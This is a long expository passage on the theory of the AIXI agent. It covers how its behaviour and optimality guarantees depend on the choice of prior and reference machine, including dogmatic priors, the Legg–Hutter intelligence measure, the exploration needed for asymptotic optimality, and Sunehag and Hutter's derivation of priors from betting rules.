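An agent's choice can depend entirely on its weights, as with the two levers. Suppose it will open one of two doors, once. A reward of 1 is behind the left door in environment A and behind the right door in environment B, and the other door has nothing behind it. One environment has a 3-bit program and the other a 10-bit program.

| Program lengths | Left door | Right door | Choice |
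|---|---|---|---|
| A has 3 bits, B has 10 | 2^−3 × 1 = 0.125 | 2^−10 × 1 ≈ 0.001 | Left |
| A has 10 bits, B has 3 | 2^−10 × 1 ≈ 0.001 | 2^−3 × 1 = 0.125 | Right |

The doors, the rewards and the rule for choosing are the same in both rows. We could get from one row to the other just by changing the reference machine to one on which B has the short program. The first agent will earn more if A is the true environment, and the second will earn more if B is. The aim of maximising reward therefore doesn't determine which weights to use. To choose them, we would need to know something about which environments are likely.

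The weights matter much more when a choice is permanent. If the agent could open a door every day, the first day's reward would reveal the environment and the agent would choose correctly from the second day on, so it would lose at most one reward through bad weights. In an example that Hutter calls HeavenHell, however, the agent's first action leads either to a reward of 1 in every later cycle or to a reward of 0 for ever. The two possible environments differ only in which action leads to heaven, so any policy that picks a definite first action gets nothing in one of them.

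### Why an agent needs some bias

A defender of Occam's razor might reply that an agent with no preferences among hypotheses would have no reason to do anything. In one sense this is right. Suppose every percept is a reward of 0 or 1 and all sequences of percepts are equally likely whatever the agent does. Over two cycles, the possible sequences are 00, 01, 10 and 11, with totals of 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the average total is 1. This average doesn't depend on the agent's policy. Over m cycles, every policy has an expected total reward of m/2.

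Experience doesn't help such an agent. Even if the left lever has produced a reward a hundred times and the right lever never has, the next reward is as likely to follow one as the other.

We get the same result if we treat all *environments* as equally likely. With two actions and two cycles, a deterministic environment is a table with six entries: a reward for each of the two first actions, and a reward for each of the four pairs of actions. There are 2^6 = 64 such tables. Whatever the agent does, its first reward is 1 in half of them. Because the entries are independent, its second reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first one was. The average total reward is again 1.

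This is a version of the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert helped to establish. Some critics have used it to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight all environments equally.

So the agent needs a prior that makes its expected rewards depend on its actions, but this prior doesn't have to favour simplicity. In some of the 64 tables, one pair of actions earns a total of 2 and another pair earns 0. Suppose the prior gives half of its weight to any one of these tables and spreads the other half evenly over all 64. The first pair of actions is then worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and the second is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The same method works for longer lives. With twenty cycles, a table has about two million entries, and most such tables have no program much shorter than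 two million bits. An agent that gives half of its weight to one of these complicated tables still has a reason to prefer some actions to others.

A preference for simplicity is also not enough to rank policies. The hypothesis that every reward is a fair coin flip, whatever the agent does, has a very short program. An agent that gave all its weight to this hypothesis would again value every policy equally.

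### What Hutter proved about such agents

In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter suggests the weights 2^−K for someone with no prior knowledge. He proves his theorems for general classes of environments and any positive weights. The table also includes a prediction result from his 2003 paper.

| Result | What it guarantees | Which weights |
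|---|---|---|
| Bayes optimality | No policy has a higher expected reward under the mixture | Any |
| Pareto optimality | No policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one | Any positive weights |
| Balanced Pareto optimality | A rival's weighted gains can't exceed its weighted losses | Any positive weights |
| Self-optimising theorem | Average reward approaches the best possible in every environment in the class | Any positive weights, if some policy can achieve this |
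| Convergence of predictions | Predictions approach the true probabilities for the actions the agent takes | Stated for 2^−K, but the argument needs only positive weights |

AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition, because it is whichever policy has the highest expected reward under its mixture. Genewein and colleagues give this as the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal. No other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, although AIXI doesn't earn the most in every individual environment. An agent defined the same way with a different prior is optimal under that prior.

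In his 2003 paper, Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", learning about as fast as any program could, but presented this as a claim that needed support. He also described a fallback, regarding AIXI as optimal by construction. Statisticians do something similar for a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. They assume that every possible chance is equally likely beforehand, work out the strategy with the highest expected winnings, and widely regard it as optimal. In AIXI, the weights 2^−K serve as this starting assumption. Hutter justifies them by Occam's razor, so AIXI's optimality in this sense can't also be an argument for the razor.

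The proof of Pareto optimality is the same as for predictors. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in AIXI's class of environments, so this property doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that acts at random.

Under balanced Pareto optimality, a rival to AIXI can earn less in some environments and more in others, but its weighted gains cannot exceed its weighted losses. Suppose a rival earns 0.01 less than AIXI in an environment with a 3-bit program and more in one with a 10-bit program. The 3-bit environment has 128 times the weight, so the rival can gain up to 1.28 in the 10-bit one. If the rival instead loses 0.01 in the 10-bit environment, it can gain at most about 0.00008 in the 3-bit one. AIXI is therefore harder to beat in simple environments than in complex ones. If the weights were swapped, an equally valid theorem would protect the agent's rewards in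 the complex environment instead.

### Learning to do as well as possible

A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if, in every environment in the class, its average reward per cycle approaches what an agent that knew the environment could earn as its lifetime grows. Hutter proves the self-optimising theorem, which states that if any self-optimising policy exists for a class, then the agent that maximises expected reward under a mixture over that class is also self-optimising.

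Suppose some rival policy's average reward per cycle is within 0.001 of the best possible in every environment in the class. The weighted average of its shortfalls is then at most 0.001. The mixture agent has the highest weighted average reward, so its weighted average shortfall is also at most 0.001. The true environment, with weight w, contributes w times the agent's shortfall there to this average. None of the other contributions is negative, so the agent's shortfall in the true environment is at most 0.001/w. If w is 1/8, the limit is 0.008. If w is 1/1,024, the limit is 1.024, which guarantees nothing when rewards lie between 0 and 1. But if the rival's shortfall shrinks to zero as the number of cycles grows, the limit on the agent's shortfall also shrinks to zero for any positive w.

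The weights thus affect how soon the guarantee becomes useful, and they matter far more here than for prediction. A predictor that gives the truth a weight of 1/1,024 loses at most 10 extra bits, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the weight. The limit on the agent's shortfall depends on the weight itself, so with the same weight it is 1,024 times the rival's shortfall.

Another of Hutter's examples shows that better proofs can't remove this difference. A lock has 1,024 combinations, exactly one of which gives a reward every time the agent enters it. Each combination takes about 10 bits to specify. Whatever order the agent tries them in, there is a lock for which it makes 1,023 mistakes before it succeeds. A predictor makes at most 10 mistakes on a sequence of that complexity because it sees the right answer after each one, whereas the agent rules out only one combination at a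 time. Hutter concludes that no useful limit on an agent's mistakes depends on K alone.

This weakens the best argument for the weights 2^−K, which was that a predictor using them does at most a fixed number of bits worse than it would with any rival weights that have a short program. For an agent, losing a fixed number of bits in the weight multiplies the limit on its shortfall by a fixed factor. A loss of 10 bits multiplies the limit by 1,024, and a loss of 100 bits makes it useless in practice.

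The theorem also requires that some self-optimising policy exist, which is a demanding condition. Hutter shows that one does for ergodic Markov decision processes. In these environments, the next observation depends only on the last observation and the latest action, and some policy keeps returning to every state, so no mistake is permanent. He sketches a policy that acts at random for about m^(2/3) of its m cycles and then does whatever looks best. Ignoring constants, an agent with a million cycles would explore for 10,000 of them (1%) and would then know the environment's probabilities to within about 1%. His proof doesn't cover agents that discount rewards by a constant factor γ per step, because they only ever look a fixed distance ahead.

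AIXI's class doesn't meet the condition, because it includes both of the HeavenHell environments and no policy does well in both. The theorem is about an agent whose mixture covers *only* a class with a self-optimising policy. An agent that is certain its mistakes are never permanent can safely experiment, whereas AIXI also has to consider environments where a mistake is permanent. *Universal Intelligence* describes the result more broadly than this, as a proof that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent could.

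Such agents have a stronger guarantee for their predictions than for their choices. By dominance, the mixture's probabilities converge to the true ones as the history grows, and with weights of 2^−K the total expected squared error is at most proportional to K. But Hutter notes that this covers only the actions the agent takes. Suppose the left lever has always given a reward of 0.5. The agent assigns 90% probability to hypotheses in which pulling the right lever ends all rewards, and 10% to hypotheses in which the right lever gives 1 forever. The expected reward for pulling right is then 0.1 per cycle, so the agent sticks to the left lever and predicts its experience perfectly. If the right lever would in fact have given 1 forever, the agent loses half of the available reward and never finds out. Enough data can correct a predictor's bad weights, but bad weights can stop an agent from collecting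 that data.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter begin with an informal definition, which is that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. For the range, they take every computable environment in which the total reward can't exceed 1. This keeps the sum of rewards finite and saves them from having to pick a discount rate. For ability, they take the agent's expected total reward, V. They then add up the results, giving each environment μ the weight 2^−K(μ):

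Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ)

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has a very low Υ, since chess is only one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A simple program that records which actions have led to reward and usually repeats them scores higher, because it does fairly well in many environments.

One of several reasons Legg and Hutter give for the weights is that there are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. As with Solomonoff's predictor, this only rules out equal weights. A measure that gave half its weight to chess would also be a legitimate weighted sum, and Deep Blue would do very well on it.

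Their main reason is that using Occam's razor is part of what people mean by intelligence. Someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 in an IQ test should answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. The test's correct answer is 10 because it comes from the simpler rule.

Legg and Hutter also say that using Occam's razor correctly can matter more than success. In their example, someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. After twelve rounds an intelligent player will have settled on yes, but the questioner plans to shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the intelligent answer. They therefore chose the weights in their measure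 so that agents are, on average, "rewarded for correctly applying Occam's razor".

The weights depend on an environment's complexity, which may have little to do with how hard it is to earn reward there. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment where the reward is always at its maximum, so even an agent that does nothing gets a perfect result. They also note that a hypothesis that leaves out much of the environment can be just as good for earning reward, if the missing parts don't affect the reward. They still weight by the complexity of the whole environment because they take Occam's razor to apply to hypotheses, not solutions.

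### Why AIXI gets the top score

AIXI is defined as the policy π that maximises V(π, ξ), the expected reward under the mixture ξ, which equals the weighted sum Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν). Setting w(ν) = 2^−K(ν) gives the formula for Υ. The measure of intelligence and AIXI's objective are therefore the same quantity, apart from technical differences in which environments they include and how they keep rewards finite. This is why AIXI gets the highest score on the measure.

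Legg and Hutter call the connection "not coincidental". They derived Υ from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that three properties of a policy are equivalent: having the maximum score, being Bayes optimal, and being balanced Pareto optimal. AIXI's top score therefore adds nothing to the claim that AIXI is Bayes optimal. The paper calls the top score "not surprising", since the score is a value in the mixture.

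The table of the two doors illustrates the circularity if we read its numbers as scores. On a measure that gives environment A the short program, the policy of opening the left door scores 0.125 and the policy of opening the right door scores about 0.001. If B has the short program instead, the scores are reversed. Any set of weights defines both a measure and an agent that scores highest on it. If we chose weights that favoured certain complex environments, the most intelligent agent by that measure would be one that expected to be in those environments.

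*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also identifies the agent with the lowest possible score, AIXI's "twin sister", which *minimises* expected reward. The twin has the same prior as AIXI, and so the same preference for simple hypotheses. It predicts the consequences of its actions just as well, but uses those predictions to avoid reward. So an agent can use Occam's razor and still get the lowest possible score, even on a measure designed to reward using it.

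Υ is still meaningful. An agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones, and Legg and Hutter argue that such an agent would be useful whether or not we call it intelligent. The circularity is a problem only if someone uses AIXI's score to show that favouring simplicity leads to more reward.

### Are these the least arbitrary weights?

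One can defend Υ by arguing that every measure of general ability has to weight its tasks somehow, and that these weights are less arbitrary than the alternatives. Ordinary IQ tests combine verbal, logical and visual puzzles in proportions that depend on the culture and theories of the people who design them. Legg and Hutter want a basis that doesn't depend on any culture or species, and they choose computation because all the general models of computation proposed so far can compute the same things. Program length sets the weights, so nobody has to decide how much chess matters compared with crosswords.

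Legg and Hutter admit that this doesn't remove the problem entirely, since changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher. They suggest allowing only machines with few states and symbols, and expect the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. They also report that attempts to identify a single simplest machine have not produced an elegant solution.

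Genewein and colleagues likewise write that AIXI's prior is "not an arbitrary choice", because algorithmic information theory gives reasons for it from first principles. They acknowledge that when we build AI for our own world, we may not care about performance averaged over all computable worlds. They also note that a more specialised algorithm may do better than AIXI on particular benchmarks, although AIXI is guaranteed to overtake it once the set of tasks is broad enough.

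The defence is reasonable for a *measure*, since a test should not favour one culture's puzzles. But weights that are neutral in this sense may not help an agent earn more reward. That depends on which environments the agent will meet, which we can't infer from the neutrality of computation. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts Υ's idea of judging intelligence by performance in a wide range of environments but rejects its appeal to Occam's razor.

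Legg and Hutter themselves consider changing the weights. No algorithm can compute K, so for a practical test they propose complexity measures that also count running time. They add that people wouldn't normally call a short program simple if it took an enormous time to run. Such a test would give much less weight to an environment with a short but very slow program, and an agent with a correspondingly different prior would score highest instead of AIXI.

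### Simple goals as well as simple worlds

A program for an environment has to print rewards as well as observations, so K measures the complexity of both together. As Genewein and colleagues put it, AIXI treats simpler reward functions, as well as simpler environments, as exponentially more likely. For example, two worlds could have the same rooms and laws of physics but different reward rules. In the first, the agent gets a reward whenever a light is on. In the second, the number of steps so far must also be prime. If the second rule adds 20 bits to the program, AIXI initially gives the second world about a millionth of the weight of the first. Υ has the same bias, so it mostly measures how well an agent achieves goals with short descriptions.

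Hutter's main reason for believing in Occam's razor was that a few short theories of physics describe virtually everything we observe. That reason is harder to apply to rewards. In his 2003 paper, Hutter expects that humans will eventually be the environment that AIXI-like agents deal with, and will decide what counts as good or bad. Although the laws of physics may be short, a description of what people want may not be. Specifying which person hands out the rewards may also take many bits, as describing our place in the universe may.

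Rewards were put inside the environment for convenience. Legg and Hutter say that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that rewards the agent according to the state of the environment. We could then keep the weights 2^−K for the laws of the environment and choose different weights for the goals, for instance by how likely people are to want them. Genewein and colleagues mention the similar option of concentrating on tasks of current or future human interest. They warn that excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, and suggest lowering the weights of those tasks instead. The agent would still maximise expected reward in the same way, and Hutter's theorems for general mixtures would still apply, because they require only positive weights.

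## Two priors that make AIXI fail

Most of AIXI's optimality results hold for any positive weights, so they do not rule out a bad choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter describe two machines on which AIXI fails badly. Both change only the programming language. A program of ℓ bits still has weight 2^−ℓ, so AIXI favours short programs exactly as before.

### A machine that scrambles actions

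The *indifference prior* makes all policies equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime of m cycles. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. On the new machine, every program begins with a key of m bits, one for each cycle. The machine swaps the agent's action for the other one if that cycle's bit is 1, and leaves it unchanged if the bit is 0. The rest of the program receives the resulting action and runs as it would on the original machine.

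All keys have the same length, so they have equal weight. With a lifetime of two cycles, the keys are 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the agent chooses 0 twice, these keys turn its actions into 00, 01, 10 and 11. If it chooses 1 and then 0, they turn its actions into 10, 11, 00 and 01, the same four pairs in a different order. So whatever the agent does, the environment receives random actions, and the expected reward is the same. Experience doesn't help, because each cycle has its own bit of the key and earlier bits carry no information about later ones. Every policy is therefore optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

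The preference for short programs is unchanged. Every program has become exactly m bits longer, so a program that was 10 bits shorter than another is still 10 bits shorter.

This machine is easy to criticise because, for an agent that lives for 1,000 cycles, it has no programs of 1,000 bits or fewer. If the agent lives longer and the machine stays the same, the machine doesn't scramble the agent's later actions and the theorem no longer holds. Leike and Hutter also point out a similar weakness in the guarantee for Solomonoff's predictor. If the shortest program for a sequence has more than m bits, a limit of K mistakes doesn't guarantee that any of the first m predictions will be right.

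### A machine that punishes departures

The *dogmatic prior* needs a much smaller change and also works for agents that live forever. We pick any computable policy π, such as "always pull the left lever", and build an environment ν that behaves exactly like the original mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. Once the agent deviates from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number we choose.

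We can get such a mixture from a machine that has two versions of every program. One version starts with a 0 and runs normally until the agent departs from π, after which it prints only zero rewards. The other version starts with a slightly longer prefix and has no such trap. In an ordinary language, the version with the trap would be longer because it would have to describe π. This machine's language has π built in, so the version with the trap is shorter.

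Suppose ε is 0.1 and values run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the maximum reward forever. The prior weights are then 0.5 for ν and 0.05 for ξ, so the odds are 10 to 1 in favor of ν. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it sees, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds unchanged however long the agent lives. The table shows the agent's options whenever ξ predicts a value above 0.1 for following π.

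| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Value of following π | Value of departing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν (with the trap) | 0.909 | More than 0.1 | 0 |
| ξ (without the trap) | 0.091 | More than 0.1 | At most 1 |
| Weighted average | | More than 0.1 | At most 0.091 |

Following π is therefore the only optimal action. The agent will deviate from π only if it comes to expect a value of 0.1 or less from following it. With a smaller ε, the agent would keep following π at even lower expected values.

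Leike and Hutter give an example in which the agent guesses the next bit of a sequence and receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess. Let π be a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for π will earn an average of 1/3 per guess, whereas random guessing would earn 1/2. AIXI may make a guess that it predicts will earn nothing, because it predicts that any other guess will probably end all its rewards.

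### What is left of AIXI's optimality

We can make AIXI copy any computable policy for as long as we like by choosing a small enough ε. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first 100 cycles is worth at most 0.00003 in total, so an agent that copies a policy for 100 cycles earns almost exactly what that policy earns. Leike and Hutter prove that this holds in every environment, including incomputable ones.

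Some computable policies score very close to the minimum on the Legg–Hutter measure Υ, for instance by storing the first 100 actions of the agent that minimises expected reward. If we make AIXI dogmatic about such a policy, it will also score close to the minimum when we measure Υ on the original machine. So an agent can maximise expected reward and weight every program by 2^−ℓ, yet have nearly the lowest possible intelligence by this measure.

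We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the machine used to define the intelligence measure. Suppose AIXI's first action is to pull the left lever. We give a weight of 0.999 to an environment in which pulling the left lever first gives reward 0 forever and any other first action gives reward 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while every policy that begins differently scores at least 0.999. Similarly, for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as we like.

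AIXI is still Bayes optimal under its own prior, but so is an AIXI that is dogmatic about doing nothing.

Pareto optimality does not help either, because every policy, even one that always takes the same action, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose a rival to some policy π does at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history. We can build an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π there, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if π is not, since its program only has to store one finite history and one action.

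Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory, dependent on the choice of the UTM", or universal Turing machine.

### Why prediction is safer than action

Solomonoff's predictor could use the dogmatic machine and still predict almost as well. With ε = 0.1, an ordinary program needs about four extra bits to run on that machine, which raises the upper limit on the predictor's mistakes by about four. But AIXI can lose most of the reward it could ever earn because of the same four bits.

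An agent's bad weights, however, can stop it from collecting the data that would correct them. The two versions of each program on the dogmatic machine differ only in what happens after the agent departs from π, so it would have to depart to find out which is right. Under its prior, departing has a lower expected reward than following π, so it never departs and the bias lasts forever.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a recent version of the guarantee for prediction. It bounds the extra loss of a predictor that approximates one machine's universal mixture, with an error of at most η, when the data come from another machine's prior. If complexities on the two machines differ by at most c bits, the extra loss is at most proportional to c + 4^c · η, regardless of the number of predictions. With an exact predictor, η is zero and only c remains, but the bound can be very large for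 an approximate one because 4^c is about a million when c is 10. Changing the machine can therefore greatly increase a real predictor's loss too, but we can calculate a limit on the increase from the two machines and the error.

Some agents are as safe as predictors, such as one that guesses bits and cares only about its next reward. If it expects π's next guess to be wrong, it has nothing to lose by guessing differently, and it doesn't care about later punishment. Once it has deviated from π and received a reward, it also knows that there was no trap.

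The other exemption covers agents whose hypotheses are all ergodic Markov decision processes, in which no mistake is permanent. An environment that gives a reward of 0 forever after one wrong action isn't in that class, so a dogmatic prior can't include it. If such an agent also looks further ahead over time, its rewards approach the best possible. This exemption depends on the agent being certain in advance that its environment is in the class, not on a preference for simplicity.

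### Can we rule out the bad machines?

An obvious reply is that nobody would choose these machines. Rathmanner and Hutter proposed admitting only "natural" machines, which have a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. We could also require the agreed machine to have a short interpreter on the new one. Leike and Hutter work out upper bounds on the lengths of both interpreters.

| New machine | Length of its interpreter on the original machine U | Length of U's interpreter on the new machine |
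|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

Here K(U) is the length of the shortest program that makes U imitate itself. The indifference machine passes the original test, because a number like 1,000 has a short description, but fails the reverse test, because m is large. The dogmatic machine can pass both. A policy like "always pull the left lever" has a short program, so K(π) is small, and −log₂ ε, rounded up, is only 4 bits for ε = 0.1 and 20 bits for ε = 0.000001. To exclude the dogmatic machine, we would have to allow only interpreters of a few bits, and then almost everything would depend on which machine we had first agreed on.

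Andrey Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could make this choice in a non-arbitrary way. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) quotes his hope that reasonable candidates would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of bits would be acceptable for his example, the complexity of the text of *War and Peace*, but a difference of four bits can make AIXI fail.

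Bauwens and colleagues also examine whether a stricter definition of a universal machine would narrow the choice. Kolmogorov required only that programs on the machine be at most a constant longer than on any other. Solomonoff's stricter definition requires the machine to imitate any other when a fixed prefix is added to the front of the other machine's programs. For ordinary complexity and the standard prefix-free version, the stricter definition excludes some machines but no complexity functions, because for every machine of Kolmogorov's kind, some machine of Solomonoff's kind assigns the same complexity to every string.

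Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* tried to measure how natural a universal machine is by how easily other machines can imitate it, on the idea that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. The machine described earlier, with a random string of a million bits built in, can imitate an ordinary machine after reading a single extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it. Müller therefore imagined a random walk. We start at some universal machine and feed it a random bit, after which it behaves like some other machine. If that machine is universal, we move to it, and then we repeat the process. If the walk eventually spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, that share would measure how natural the machine was. We could then use these shares to average over all machines instead of choosing one.

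Müller proved that the walk never settles. There is an endless chain of universal machines, each more likely than the last to lead to the next, so the walk can drift along it forever. He compares these machines to a computer virus because each one mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself.

Müller also found a more general obstacle, which he argues every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will meet. Suppose a set of machines gave a stable answer. We could take any computable rule for renaming strings, such as one that swaps a million zeros with some random-looking string of the same length, and apply it to the output of every machine in the set. The renamed machines would imitate one another exactly as the originals did, so they would give an equally stable answer in which different strings are simple. Some restricted sets of machines do give a stable answer, but then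 we have to justify the restriction.

More recent work hasn't removed the choice either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior over the machines and mixes their predictions. If the mixture includes all universal machines, it can produce only the same class of priors that we could get by choosing one machine. The paper concludes that if some universal machines are better for induction than others, we can't single them out while leaving the weights on machines arbitrary. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone could agree on a minimal machine as a "Schelling point", an option that people settle on because they expect others to do the same. Individuals could still write programs in their favourite languages by adding an interpreter. Such a convention would keep the constants in theorems about prediction small. For an agent,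 though, it would fix the prior without giving us any reason to expect that it suits the agent's world.

### Even a good machine is not enough

Suppose we did find a perfectly natural machine. AIXI would still fail in some computable environments, because it eventually stops exploring.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards for a learning agent. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment in the class, its value converges to the best possible value from the agent's current position. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if this convergence holds on average over time, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, but they must become increasingly rare. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI met the weak standard for all computable environments. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that neither AIXI nor any other Bayesian agent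 with a fixed prior meets it.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example of why a Bayesian agent stops exploring. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives 0 at first and may start giving 1 at some unknown step. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to this never happening and spreads the other half over the possible starting steps, with less for later ones. Its discount factor is 0.9.

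At the start, trying the risky action once and then returning to the safe one if it fails is worth 0.5875. Never trying it is worth 0.5, so the agent should explore. Suppose it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets 0. The probability that the action will ever give reward has fallen to 1/103. Trying again is worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1, or about 0.455. This is less than 0.5, so the agent is right to give up, given its beliefs. But if the risky action starts giving reward at step 1,000, the agent never finds out, and from then on it earns half of what it could.

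The choice of machine does not cause this failure. The weights in any prior sum to at most 1, so later and later starting steps must get less and less weight, and at some point another attempt is no longer worthwhile.

### Exploration as a remedy

The remedy is to make the agent explore more than would be optimal under its prior. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter wrote in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that weak asymptotic optimality was the only standard then known for general environments that was neither trivial nor dependent on a subjective choice. The table lists agents that meet this standard or a similar one.

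| Agent | How it explores | What it achieves in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent | Acts at random in bursts that become rarer and longer | Weak optimality in deterministic computable environments |
| Thompson sampling | Draws one environment from its posterior, acts for a while as if it were the true one, then draws again | Weak optimality |
| BayesExp | Switches from collecting reward to gathering information whenever it expects to learn enough | Weak optimality |
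| Inq | Explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn | Strong optimality, if it looks only a bounded distance ahead |
| AIQI | Acts at random in a small, fixed share of cycles | Values within any chosen ε of the best possible |

Meulemans and colleagues also recommend adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, to AIXI to deal with dogmatic priors. Another approach is optimism, in which the agent acts on the most favourable hypotheses that still fit its experience. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves that this works for any finite class of environments. The paper notes that a Bayesian agent can fail even in a finite class of deterministic environments, all of which it gives positive weight.

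What an agent can achieve depends on how far ahead it looks. Lattimore and Hutter's agent works when the discount factor is constant, but they prove that no policy can meet even the weak standard if the distance the agent looks ahead grows in proportion to its age. Its bursts of exploration would have to become so long that they used up too much of its life. Putnam's diagonal argument also rules out every deterministic computable policy. For any such policy, some computable environment gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy would choose, so the policy fails to meet the weak standard.

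Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal; *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* makes the restriction to deterministic policies explicit. Suppose that "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop choosing "down" many times in a row. Another environment looks the same until then, but in it a long enough run of "down" would unlock a reward of 1 for every further "down". The policy never discovers this, so its value is at most 0.5 when at least 0.75 was available. Inq, the agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), avoids this limit by exploring at random. That paper left open whether an agent that looks ever further ahead can also be strongly optimal.

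The newest agent in the table, AIQI, comes from *A Model-Free Universal AI*. It uses universal induction to predict the total reward that will follow each action, without modeling its environment, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. To guarantee that AIQI ends up within 0.1 of the best possible value with a discount factor of 0.9, the theorem requires it to act at random in at most one cycle in 1,000. AIXI has no such guarantee. As with every deterministic policy, there is some environment in which it repeatedly falls short of the best possible value by about 0.25 or more. AIQI's guarantee holds only if the correct way of predicting its rewards is among its hypotheses.

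Leike and Hutter note that, to explore, BayesExp has to take actions that are very likely, by its own estimate, to be extremely damaging or dangerous. They add that an agent can satisfy the weak standard by walking into a trap, because the standard compares it only with what is still possible from its current situation, and every action is optimal once none can bring any reward.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this danger is general. They assume that the true environment never offers nearly maximal reward forever. A strongly optimal agent must then try everything it can infinitely often. If it gave up on some course of action after n attempts, it would fail in a computable environment where attempt n + 1 leads to maximal reward forever. So if the agent keeps getting opportunities to destroy itself, each with at least some fixed chance of success, it will eventually do so. With a one in 1,000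 chance per attempt, it would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of surviving 10,000 attempts. The agent can avoid this only by losing the ability to destroy itself, which the paper counts as being incapacitated.

The paper's alternative is an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and it consults the mentor less and less. Matching or exceeding the mentor is a more modest goal, and the agent's safety depends on choosing a mentor who avoids disasters.

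None of these guarantees relies on simplicity. When Lattimore and Hutter's agent isn't exploring, it acts on the first environment in a list that fits its history, and their proof works for any ordering of the list. AIQI's proof requires only that the correct predictor have a positive weight. An agent has to keep testing possibilities that a simplicity prior gives almost no weight if it is to be sure of doing well in every computable environment. One such possibility is a lever that starts giving reward after some enormous, arbitrary number of pulls. AIXI stops testing these possibilities because it maximises expected reward under that prior.

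## Deriving the prior from rules for accepting bets

If almost everything AIXI does can depend on its prior, we need a reason to choose one prior over another. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) try to give such a reason by deriving the prior from demands on an agent's behaviour, without first assuming that the agent has probabilities. If the derivation relied only on the pursuit of reward, it would show that a preference for simplicity follows from that pursuit.

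In Sunehag and Hutter's set-up, a program on the reference machine generates a sequence of bits, and the agent has to guess the program. Its reward depends on both the guess and the true program. For example, if only the next bit matters, the reward can be 1 when the two programs output the same next bit and −1 when they don't. Sunehag and Hutter require the agent to meet four conditions.

| Principle | What it demands | What it contributes | What could happen without it |
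|---|---|---|---|
| Computability | The agent gives its guess as a program for the reference machine | The list of alternatives | The alternatives might not be programs, and so might have no program lengths |
| Rationality | The agent's choices fit together as the rewards vary | Probabilities for the alternatives | The agent could name the same short program every time, whatever the rewards |
| Indifference | The first choice depends only on the rewards and the programs' lengths | The values of those probabilities | The agent could start with any beliefs |
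| Time consistency | The agent keeps a guess that fits the new data, if the rewards stay the same | Bayes' rule | The agent could later drop the beliefs it started with |

Program length appears only in the demand for indifference. The demand for rationality is what turns rewards into probabilities, so we need to see what follows from it alone.

### Consistent bets

A bet here is a list of rewards, one for each program that might be the true one. The agent can accept the bet, or reject it and get nothing. Sunehag and Hutter's rules for a rational agent are:

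- It has an opinion on every bet, and it is willing to accept a bet exactly when it is willing to reject the opposite bet, in which gains and losses trade places.
- If it accepts two bets, it also accepts both together, and any positive multiple of either.
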